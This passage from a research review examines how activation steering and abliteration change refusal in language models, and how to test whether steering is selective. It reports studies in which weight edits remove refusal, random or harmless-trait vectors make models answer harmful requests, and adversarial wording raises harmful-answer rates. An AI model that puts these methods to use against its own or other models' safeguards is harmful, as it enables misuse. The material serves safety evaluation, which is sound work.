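An attention component consists of several heads, and each head does two jobs. It computes attention scores, which determine how much information to take from each earlier token, and it computes values, which determine what information to take. Suppose the steering vector αr is added at every token, the head gives weight aⱼ to token j, and a matrix V turns each activation into a value. The head's output is then

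Σ aⱼ V(hⱼ + αr) = Σ aⱼ Vhⱼ + αVr,

because the weights add up to 1. The extra term αVr is the same wherever the head attends. A head that gives 70% of its weight to one token and 30% to another adds as much of it as a head that looks at only one token. With the model's rescaling included, the size of the extra term varies with the prompt, but its direction stays the same.

The derivation covers only the vector's direct effect through values. Steering could also change the attention scores. To test this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, Cheng and colleagues steered each model while keeping all its attention scores as they were without steering. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average. Keeping the values unsteered instead reduced it by 64%, and blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by about 45%. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by adding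 content that the heads and MLPs pass on, and very little by changing which parts of the request the model attends to.

This result may not apply to other kinds of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies vectors added to attention queries, one of the two inputs to the attention scores. Those vectors work by redirecting attention, and can damage performance by drawing attention away from tokens the task depends on.

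Cheng and colleagues also found that about 8–11% of the connections between components after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. Vectors that the team had trained, instead of computing from averages, used largely the same connections. The sets for any two vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, even though the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Directions with low cosine similarity can therefore act through largely the same connections, which fits the similar trade-offs found for different refusal directions.

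Steering that acts through a small set of connections will still affect most prompts if most prompts use those connections on the way to a refusal. The study can't show how uniform the effect is for borderline requests, because it used clearly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, and traced only cases where steering changed the response.

It also suggests that harm and refusal are not fully separated in practice. The researchers checked which words the heads' extra terms made more likely and found some about prohibition, such as "forbidding", and others about harm, such as "malignant". They computed their difference of means from harmful and harmless prompts, so a contrast that mixes harm with refusal could explain this result.

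### One vector, four tasks

Steering along one direction can have different effects at different strengths, whereas all the explanations so far assume that more strength produces more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trains a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and towards that task alone. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

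In a linear system this would be impossible, because doubling the strength would double every effect and leave the balance between the four tasks unchanged. Contrary to another common assumption, adding two vectors doesn't always combine their effects. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

These results refute the general claim that a direction represents one feature and its length represents how strongly that feature is present. They also undermine the assumption that an intervention that is safe at one strength must be safe at another, or that two interventions that are each selective must remain selective when combined.

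Hewitt used optimisation to search for vectors with these unusual properties, so the results do not show that refusal directions share them. A vector computed as a difference of means may have none of them. Hewitt accepts that some directions could be truly linear, but rejects the objection that trained vectors are less natural than averages of activations, and challenges anyone who relies on that distinction to define it. Even without a definition, the objection has some force here, because refusal steering depends on how the directions in actual use behave, and most of them raise refusal steadily over the strengths tested.

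Non-linearity could still make steering blunter. Steering more strongly along a refusal direction might trigger behaviours that were absent at lower strengths, and measurements at one or two strengths would not show the strength at which they begin.

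## Which other behaviours change when a model is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes many others. Removing the refusal direction made models more optimistic about share prices, and steering models towards harmless traits made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Most of the experiments described so far counted only refusals, abstentions or correct answers, so they would have missed a change in optimism. Off-target effects follow some regular patterns. Measuring how close a steering direction is to the refusal direction is the quickest way to look for these effects, but it is unreliable.

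### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

The broadest measurement is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, use of analogies, writing unit tests and strictness in refusing, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along one direction at a time and measured all 67 behaviours in the replies. Some directions did not reliably change even the behaviour they were computed for, which left 47 to 52 usable directions per model.

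Some behaviours appear only in response to certain prompts, so the researchers used 96 prompts from six varied sets. One set contained ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", and another contained borderline harmful requests. For each direction, they chose five steering strengths and generated four replies to every prompt at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply for every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

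This gives 20 ratings of each behaviour for each prompt. The researchers fitted a straight line to show how the rating changes with steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts:

Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ βᵢⱼₚ

Here βᵢⱼₚ is the slope for behaviour j on prompt p when the model is steered along direction i, and P is the number of prompts. The usable range of steering strengths differs between directions, so the researchers report the change over the whole range, Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ, where wᵢ is the width of the range. If the strengths run from −1 to 1 and the average slope is 0.2, the rating rises by Δ = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points from one end of the range to the other.

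For each direction, the researchers used the widest range of steering strengths in which replies did not become highly repetitive or much less probable under the unsteered model. On Gemma-3-4B, the widest of these ranges was about seven times as wide as the narrowest. The results therefore compare directions near the point where text starts to deteriorate, not at strengths that have equal effects on the intended behaviour.

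An entry in this matrix can't show whether steering is selective, because the entry averages over prompts of every kind. If steering made a model refuse more harmful requests and fewer benign ones, the two changes could cancel out and leave the entry near zero.

### Many small effects and one large pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Each direction changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. Most of the significant effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, and only 7% to 23% exceeded half a point. Some were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

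Steering along random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on the particular direction rather than on disturbing the model in general. However, this control covered just six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. The main measurements are better supported, because when Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86.

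One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It ranges from short answers to ones where the model adds more suggestions, examples and background. Many directions with different names therefore partly control how much the model elaborates.

Steering seems to create most of the pattern. Several of the 67 behaviours overlap in meaning, so their ratings could have varied together even without steering, but the strongest pattern in unsteered replies explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. The pattern also consists of more than longer replies earning higher ratings, since reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the side effects.

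The pattern's connection with refusal depends on the model. On the two Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviours remained after the researchers subtracted the pattern. On Qwen, strictness in refusing followed the pattern more closely than about four-fifths of the other behaviours did. A vector meant to make Qwen more concise could therefore also change how readily it refuses.

### Why cosine similarity is a weak safety check

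Ong and colleagues found two problems with a common precaution, which is to compute the cosine similarity between a new steering direction and the refusal direction. If the similarity is close to zero, people assume that steering along the new direction won't affect refusal.

Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour comes first, so a prediction based on it must be wrong about at least one effect in each of these pairs.

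This argument alone would not make the check useless, because a symmetric rule could still predict the sign of up to 87% of the effects if 26% of pairs have opposite signs. Cosine similarity has a bigger problem, which is that it predicted poorly in general. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and less than 1% on Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so choosing one requires measuring the side effects it is supposed to predict.

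The check also failed for refusal in particular. A steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction should correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models, and no 95% confidence interval extended above 0.19. Bas and Novak (2025), whom Ong and colleagues cite, had also found in *What Can We Actually Steer?* that similarity between vectors poorly predicts what steering does.

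Steering along one direction can change the behaviour associated with another, even when the two directions have a cosine similarity of zero. Suppose the steering directions for two behaviours are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), but the model expresses those behaviours according to r₁ = (1, −0.5) and r₂ = (0.5, 1). Steering along v₁ then changes the second behaviour by r₂·v₁ = 0.5, and steering along v₂ changes the first by r₁·v₂ = −0.5.

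### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' own forecasting method uses this distinction between the direction that steers and the direction that reads out a behaviour. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour on the activations of a later layer, and a linear map W that predicts those activations from the ones at the steering layer. Their forecast for the effect of direction i on behaviour j is

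rⱼ·(Wvᵢ),

where rⱼ is the probe's direction. Training takes one or two thousand unsteered replies, whereas measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered ones.

The forecasts ranked side effects better than cosine similarity did, but not accurately. Their average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. The strongest tenth of the forecasts had the right sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got the sign right in 66–75% of its own strongest predictions, which was within the margin of error of the forecasts' result.

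The strongest tenth of the forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest real effects. Someone planning to steer a model could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but could not safely skip the other tests.

The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers measured. The behaviour measured explained 34–49% of the variance, while the steering direction explained 5–15%. Some behaviours seem to change easily whatever the model is steered towards.

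Directions with high cosine similarity tend to have similar side effects, even though their similarity poorly predicts how steering for one behaviour changes the other. When the researchers predicted a direction's side effects by copying those of the most similar direction they had already measured, the rank correlation rose to 0.47–0.52.

All these results depend on ratings by a language model. A second model largely agreed with the ratings, but human support for them is limited. One of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the agreed standard on only four, including detection of harmful intent.

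### Removing refusal where there is nothing to refuse

Ong and colleagues steered models while the models were running. Abliteration instead edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction, and many people download models edited this way. Its supporters say it removes refusal and changes nothing else. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim with a task the original models never refused.

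Fafuła compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with an abliterated version of each on a stock prediction task. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company. It then had to predict whether the share price would rise or fall, state its confidence and name a weakness in its decision. Every model made five decisions about each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, or 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Weekly price movements are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reading the same briefs probably reflects inclination rather than skill.

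The table shows how the abliterated models differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the admitted weakness | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of it | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

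Both abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals. The market's rise over the period does not explain the difference, because both models in each pair received the same information. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The abliterated models did not seem to have lost much general ability. All the models produced correctly formatted answers, and Qwen's scores on the other instruction-following checks did not change.

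Confidence moved in opposite directions, though Gemma's average fell only slightly. The change in Gemma is clearer in the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less, which rose from 16% to 30%. Its decisions were no less consistent, however. All four models made the same decision in 91–95% of repeated samples, so stated confidence changed without a matching change in consistency.

Fafuła argues that abliteration did not just release opinions that refusal had suppressed, because the original models never refused this task and abliteration did not shift every model's confidence in the same direction. But even without refusals, ablation can change activations on harmless prompts, and if the component it removes also reflects risk or caution, the model could become more optimistic. Fafuła did not measure this and leaves the mechanism to future work.

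### How far the optimism result can be trusted

Fafuła registered three main predictions before collecting the data, and only the rise in optimism held up as registered. The second prediction was that abliteration would reduce the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but these made up no more than 0.2% of any model's decisions, so there was almost nothing to reduce. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and at that threshold Gemma's share of low-confidence decisions rose instead of falling.

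The third prediction was that the abliterated models would express less doubt in words. Fafuła had promised to choose the list of doubt words before the run but did so only afterwards, and the choice affects the result. Abliterated Gemma used fewer words about risk and uncertainty but more concessions such as "although". If concessions also count as doubt, its fall of 0.95 doubt words per 100 words becomes a rise of 0.43.

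Two other departures from the plan matter less. The analysis used individual decisions instead of the majority view for each company and week, but it allowed for correlation between decisions in the same week, which widens the margin of error. The decision to extend the test from 20 large companies to 60 also relied partly on a run that Fafuła later discarded.

Fafuła discarded that run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template. The template garbled the instructions at the start of the prompt. Fafuła repeated the run with the right template and then checked that both versions received identical prompts. Without that check, an effect of the template could have been mistaken for an effect of removing refusal.

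The main limit is that there are only two pairs of models. If optimism were equally likely to rise or fall in each, both would rise one time in four. The margins of error come from variation between weeks, so they don't indicate how a third model would respond. The same publisher released both abliterated versions, and its exact procedure is not public.

The study did not compare the edited models with a model that had lost a random direction of similar size, so it shows that these edited models make different decisions, but not that the refusal direction is responsible. It also used only one role, one task and one language, Polish. The optimism could be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable.

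### Harmless traits that weaken refusal

Steering for unrelated traits can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect for vectors that make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON. Steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and made the activations for harmful prompts more similar to those for benign ones. Ong and colleagues also cite the evaluation framework SteeringSafety (2025) among earlier work on the side effects of steering.

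Steering along even a random direction can make a model answer harmful requests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models on 100 harmful requests that every model refused without steering. With random directions, the models gave harmful answers 1–13% of the time, depending on the model and request. At strengths that largely preserved general ability, the average was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with sparse autoencoder features produced a similar rate on Llama, and many of the most disruptive features stood for harmless concepts. One feature for modal verbs, such as "can" and "should", led to harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests.

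The experiment shows that strong enough steering can break some refusals, but without matched benign requests it can't show whether steering in random directions favours compliance overall. The researchers also counted incoherent replies as safe, so when stronger steering eventually made Falcon3-7B produce nonsense, its rate of harmful answers fell without the model becoming safer.

These results seem to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that random directions did almost nothing, but that finding rests on average ratings, which can hide a few serious failures. If 4% of replies to harmful requests dropped from the top of a four-point refusal scale to the bottom, the average rating for those requests would fall by 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 points. The fall would be only 0.02 points when averaged over six equal sets of prompts, if just one set contained harmful requests. The pushes behind the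 4.6% and 3.8% figures were also probably larger, at least five times as large relative to the size of the activations as any in Ong and colleagues' main experiments on the Gemma models.

### When similarity to the refusal direction does predict the effect

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, took a more favourable view of cosine similarity. They steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measured how often the models gave harmful answers, both to plain requests and to requests with simple wording meant to get round refusals. On plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the adversarial wording, steering towards some traits raised the rate by up to 57 points, and steering towards others lowered it by up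 to 50.

In five of the six models, a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variance in these effects under one type of adversarial wording. Models gave harmful answers more often when the vector pointed away from the refusal direction and less often when it pointed towards it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, similarity explained only 2%.

Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues' results conflict with those of Ong and colleagues. Li and colleagues' statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, and in a set that small, a few extreme vectors can produce a high correlation. Ong and colleagues tested about 50. They also averaged refusal over many prompts that gave the model little reason to refuse, while Li and colleagues used harmful requests whose wording had already weakened refusal. The two teams also built their refusal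 directions from different contrasts. Korznikov and colleagues' results agree better with Ong's, since the harmful features they checked had cosine similarities near zero with a refusal direction. A strongly negative similarity may therefore be a useful warning, but a similarity near zero doesn't show that a vector is safe.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues also removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered with the rest. The average change in harmful answers shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from the rest of the vector, even in models where similarity predicted the effect almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the remainder may overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed. Similarity could also be a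 marker for some other difference between the vectors, such as a general tendency to comply.

The effects on benign requests suggest that these vectors often change how readily a model refuses in general. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector pointed away from the refusal direction, and steering along it reduced false refusals. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed towards the refusal direction and sharply increased false refusals. It also reduced harmful answers to adversarially worded prompts, so a safety test without benign prompts would have made it look like an improvement.

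### Reducing the safety cost

In a later study, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better component to remove. They used vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). From each steering vector v they computed

v* = v − (u·v)u,

where u is a direction of length one that they found by optimisation instead of taking the known refusal direction. They searched for a u that restored refusal of harmful requests, subject to two constraints. The new vector had to keep nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour, and it was not supposed to make refusals of benign prompts more likely than in the unsteered model.

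The table shows the average rate of harmful answers over the three behaviours and seven test conditions, six of them adversarial.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

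Removing the learned direction brought the rate back to roughly the unsteered level or lower, including under three types of attack that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. After the removal, the vectors' intended effect on behaviour averaged 105% of its original size on Qwen2.5-7B, 88% on Qwen2.5-14B and 113% on Llama.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a steering vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that steers. The evidence that their correction works is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Steering with the corrected vector v* at strength α is the same as steering with the original vector v at that strength and adding a second vector, −α(u·v)u. The experiment shows that a well-chosen second vector can offset the harm to safety, but it could do so even if v had no distinct harmful part. On both Qwen models, the average rate of harmful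 answers fell below the unsteered level, so the correction did more than undo the damage.

With the corrected vectors, false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose slightly, to at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate. On Llama, steering towards the three behaviours with the original vectors had reduced false refusals by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the correction removed most or all of that reduction. Part of the safety gain on Llama may therefore have come from the model refusing more readily in general.

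The constraints limited this tendency. When Li and Kasneci removed the limit on false refusals for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose to 13.2 points above the unsteered rate. When they removed both constraints, false refusals rose by 50.4 points, while harmful answers fell only 2.3 points further than with the full method.

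## How can matched groups of prompts show whether steering is selective?

Researchers can test whether steering is selective by running matched prompts from the target and guard cells with and without steering, then counting how many responses change from refusal to compliance and how many change the other way. This procedure can be called a "paired-cell sign test", which is not an established term, though all its parts are standard. It is harder to show that steering leaves the guard cell alone than that it changes the target cell, because a test with too few prompts may find no damage even when there is some.

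### From matched prompts to counts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a target cell and a guard cell according to the right response to each prompt, and set the largest acceptable change in the guard cell.
2. Match the prompts in the two cells by topic and form.
3. Run every prompt with and without steering, and keep everything else the same.
4. In each cell, count the responses that change from refusal to answer and those that change from answer to refusal.
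5. Test each cell for a change in one direction.
6. Compare the cells, and check the guard cell against the limit from step 1.

If the aim is to reduce over-refusal, a matched pair might consist of two requests for how to open a locked car without its key, one where the car belongs to the user (target) and one where it belongs to a neighbour (guard). If the harmful prompts were longer than the harmless ones or covered different subjects, those differences could explain why steering changed one cell more than the other. The guard cell should also include some prompts that the model only just refuses, since a uniform shift changes the responses to those first.

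In their study of side effects, Ong and colleagues followed the sensible rule that a prompt should give the behaviour a chance to appear without asking for it. For refusal, they adapted borderline prompts from the safe half of XSTest. But they accepted a set of prompts only if, in a trial run, steering changed the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other. This screening would bias a test of selectivity because it tends to remove the prompts on which steering is blunt.

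Step 4 counts switches both to and from refusal because they can largely cancel out in the overall refusal rate. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, adding an instruction about unsafe requests lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on 900 questions by only 1.6 percentage points. Yet 14% of the responses switched, 6.3% from answer to refusal and 7.9% from refusal to answer.

### The exact sign test

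If steering has no effect, a response that differs between the two runs is as likely to have changed one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of changes in one direction, c the number in the other, n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. Prompts whose response stayed the same drop out of the calculation.

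For yes/no outcomes, the sign test is the same calculation as McNemar's exact test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe as a binomial test on the pairs that disagree. The sign test also works for graded outcomes, such as a rating of how fully a reply refuses. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, used both tests to compare two versions of the software that runs a coding agent, applying McNemar's test to the number of tasks solved and the sign test to the fraction of required repairs made on each task. Lewis points out that the sign test's p-value concerns only the direction of the changes, so a report also needs to give their size.

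The table shows an invented result for steering meant to reduce over-refusal.

| | Benign prompts (target) | Harmful prompts (guard) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to answer | 30 | 11 |
| Answer to refusal | 2 | 1 |
| No change | 18 | 38 |
| Net change towards answering | 56 points | 20 points |
| Exact two-sided p | 0.0000002 | 0.006 |

For the guard cell, n is 12 and m is 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 12)/4096 = 0.006. Steering was not selective, even though it changed the target cell almost three times as much as the guard cell. The model now complies with 11 harmful requests that it refused before, which is 22% of the guard cell and far above a margin of, say, two percentage points.

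If each benign prompt is paired with a harmful one, researchers can compare the two prompts in each pair. Suppose the benign prompt moved further towards an answer in 22 of the 50 pairs, the harmful prompt moved further in 4, and the two moved equally in 24. A sign test on 22 against 4 gives p = 0.0005. If the prompts aren't paired one to one, researchers can instead calculate a confidence interval for the difference in net change between benign and harmful prompts. Here the difference is 36 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 56. Both calculations show that steering affects benign prompts more, but neither shows that it leaves harmful prompts unaffected.

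### Why a quiet guard cell proves little

A significant p-value in the target cell and a nonsignificant one in the guard cell do not show that steering is selective. If five of the 50 harmful prompts in the guard cell change to compliance and none change the other way, p is 2/32 = 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. But 10% of the cell has changed, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

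*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) faced this problem when comparing automatic and human judges of recorded speech. Only two of its 48 small cells reached p < 0.05 on McNemar's exact test, and in both, the judges disagreed on all eight clips in the same direction. Cells with five disagreements, all in one direction, did not reach that threshold. The researchers treat those cells as too small to show whether the judges agree, not as evidence that they do.

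The exact test is also more conservative than it needs to be. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, Fagerland and colleagues found that its false positive rate averaged 2.0%, below the nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which for an uneven split subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value. For five changes in one direction and none in the other, this gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.031. The mid-p test's false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. An overly conservative test makes false claims of success rarer in a target cell, but it also makes damage easier to miss in a guard cell.

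Steering may still cause some damage even if a guard cell shows no changes. If the true rate of change is r, the chance of seeing no changes in 50 independent prompts is (1 − r)⁵⁰. That chance is still 5% when r is 5.8%, so seeing no changes is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

An equivalence margin, the limit set in step 1, deals with this. Researchers can claim the guard cell is protected only if the upper end of a confidence interval falls below the margin. For a margin of two percentage points and a one-sided 95% interval, they would need at least 149 prompts if none change, or 236 if one does. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undetermined. In the worked example, the interval for new compliance starts above 11%, so the steering clearly fails.

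### A margin used to show that two vectors do the same thing

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a preset margin in a steering experiment. They built vectors to steer three models towards Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and towards utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Another language model then scored each response to a moral dilemma from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. The selectivity of a vector v built for framework t is

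Sel(v) = (change in the score for t) − (change in the score for the other framework).

This formula compares two scores on one response, whereas the paired-cell test compares one score across two kinds of prompt. In either case, a change that affects both values being compared equally cancels out.

Xu and Sun chose a margin of 1/12, half a point on their scoring scheme, before they scored the eight test dilemmas. They would conclude that the vectors had no useful selectivity only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval lay below 1/12 and an exact sign-flip test confirmed it. A sign-flip test takes one value per dilemma and recalculates the average for all 2⁸ = 256 ways of giving the eight values a plus or a minus sign. Unlike the ordinary sign test, it uses the size of each value as well as its sign.

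All 18 combinations of model, construction method and strength fell below the margin. The vectors for both frameworks moved both scores in the same way, and many pairs of responses were identical word for word. Identical responses are useful evidence because we can confirm that they match without relying on a judge. Likewise, if a steered reply in a guard cell is identical to the unsteered one, there is no change for a judge to miss.

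The experiment also included a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear. When Xu and Sun asked the models in words to use one framework, selectivity was between 0.75 and 1, so the test could detect selectivity where it existed. A guard-cell test needs a similar control, such as an intervention known to be blunt, to show that the guard responses can change.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also uses sign-flip tests for steering. It requires steering forwards to raise a score and steering backwards to lower it. It corrects the p-values for the number of comparisons at each strength but not across strengths, and treats its comparison of strengths as descriptive. This matters for selectivity because someone who tries enough strengths will probably find one where, by chance, the guard cell shows little change. Choosing the strength on separate prompts avoids this problem.

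### Responses that change without steering

A model that samples its words at random can respond differently to the same prompt on two runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this in models that make clinical decisions about invented patients, such as whether to admit someone to hospital. Two runs of their main model on identical input disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

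If the probability of refusing a prompt is p without steering and q with it, the probability that the two responses differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The term 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two unsteered responses disagree, and 2q(1 − q) is the same probability for two steered responses. If steering raises the probability of refusal from p = 0.3 to q = 0.4, the steered and unsteered responses differ 46% of the time, but 45 of those 46 points come from ordinary randomness. The total number of changes is therefore a poor measure of steering's effect. The net change is more informative because its expected value is q − p, or 10 points here.

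Bellibatlu and colleagues show that McNemar's exact test remains valid with only one response per condition for each case, because random changes are equally likely in both directions. But the test can have little power. In their simulations, it detected a uniform shift of 10 percentage points only 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. These rates depend on how often their main model's responses to the same case varied, but they suggest that a test on a guard cell of 50 prompts could easily miss serious damage.

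Randomness causes a worse problem when researchers choose cells by the model's baseline behaviour. Suppose they collect 50 benign prompts that the model refused on one run, and that the model refuses each of these 80% of the time. On a second run without steering, the model would answer about 10 of them. No response could change the other way, because every first response was a refusal. Ten changes in one direction and none in the other give p = 0.002, even if the intervention did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by using the first run only to choose the prompts and then drawing a new unsteered response for the comparison.

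Switching off random sampling does not remove the problem. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did so, three of the four models on their own computer became fully consistent, but the fourth and a model on a company's server did not. Fully consistent models have a different drawback. A new baseline run only reproduces the same refusals, so any disturbance that flips borderline responses will seem to push them all one way.

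The random-direction control in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* shows how misleading it could be to test only prompts that the unsteered model refuses. Steering InternVL3-2B along a random direction turned 32 answers into refusals and 33 refusals into answers, so it had almost no net effect. A researcher who tested only the 125 of 900 questions that the unsteered model had refused would have found 33 changes to answers and none to refusals, which would look like strong evidence that the random direction reduces refusal. Researchers can detect changes in both directions if they define cells by the right response and keep both refused and answered prompts in them.

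### Opposing effects and ceilings

Real effects can also cancel out, leaving a small net change. In another simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the probability rose by 10 points for half the cases and fell by 10 points for the rest. Even with 300 cases, McNemar's test was significant only 5% of the time.

In a guard cell, new compliance and new refusals may not matter equally. If steering makes a model comply with ten harmful requests it used to refuse, and refuse ten others it used to answer, the net change is zero and p is 1. Someone worried about misuse would still want to know about the ten new cases of compliance. A margin should therefore apply to harmful changes as well as to the net change. If the model samples its words, researchers also need an unsteered rerun to see how many such changes happen without steering. Reporting each topic separately can reveal effects that cancel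 out across topics, provided the team chooses the topics in advance.

Ceiling effects distort comparisons between cells, because a model that already refuses nearly every prompt in a cell can hardly refuse more. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* includes a clear example. The table shows how steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards refusal changed its refusal rate for two kinds of unanswerable question, with and without an added instruction to refuse when the evidence is insufficient.

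| Added instruction | Questions with a false premise | Subjective or philosophical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% to 77.7% (+6.4) | 6.2% to 8.2% (+2.0) |
| After the question | 95.2% to 97.9% (+2.7) | 68.2% to 82.3% (+14.1) |

Steering seems to affect false-premise questions more than subjective ones without the instruction, and much less with it. But with the instruction, the model answered only 4.8% of false-premise questions before steering, so steering could raise their refusal rate by at most 4.8 points. It turned more than half of those answers into refusals.

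If the false-premise questions had been the guard cell, the small rise of 2.7 points could have been mistaken for evidence of selective steering. Matching the cells on their unsteered refusal rate makes such comparisons fairer. When researchers can't do this, they should report how many responses in each cell could still have changed.

### More than a shift of the threshold

A uniform shift of the refusal threshold might explain much of the gap between the cells in the worked example. Suppose the unsteered model refused 39 of the 50 benign prompts and 49 of the 50 harmful ones. After the changes in the table, it would refuse 11 benign prompts and 39 harmful ones. In the threshold model, reducing benign refusals from 78% to 22% takes a shift of 1.54 standard deviations. The same shift would reduce harmful refusals from 98% to about 70%, or 35 of the 50.

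After steering, the model still refused 39 harmful prompts, only four more than this simple shift would leave. That prediction is very uncertain because it depends on a baseline in which the model answered only one harmful prompt. The gap between 56 and 20 points is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself separates benign requests from harmful ones.

A stronger test would produce the shift directly, by adding a constant to the model's score for refusing, much as Dong and colleagues did for decisions about whether to act. Researchers would choose the constant so that it changes the target cell by the same amount as steering does, then compare the guard responses under the two interventions prompt by prompt with McNemar's test. If the direction separates the cells, steering along it should damage the guard cell less than adding the constant does. This comparison matters especially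 for refusal because Joad and colleagues found nearly the same trade-off along all their refusal directions.

A direction can beat a threshold shift without staying within a guard margin, or the reverse. It could do less damage than the shift and still make the model comply with too many harmful requests. It could also stay within the margin without beating the shift, if all the guard prompts are so clearly harmful that the model refuses them under either intervention.

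### Why twelve results may not be twelve pieces of evidence

Researchers often repeat a test on several models and datasets. Suppose they try 12 combinations, and the target cell changes more than the guard cell in 10 of them. The sign test gives

p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4096 = 0.039.

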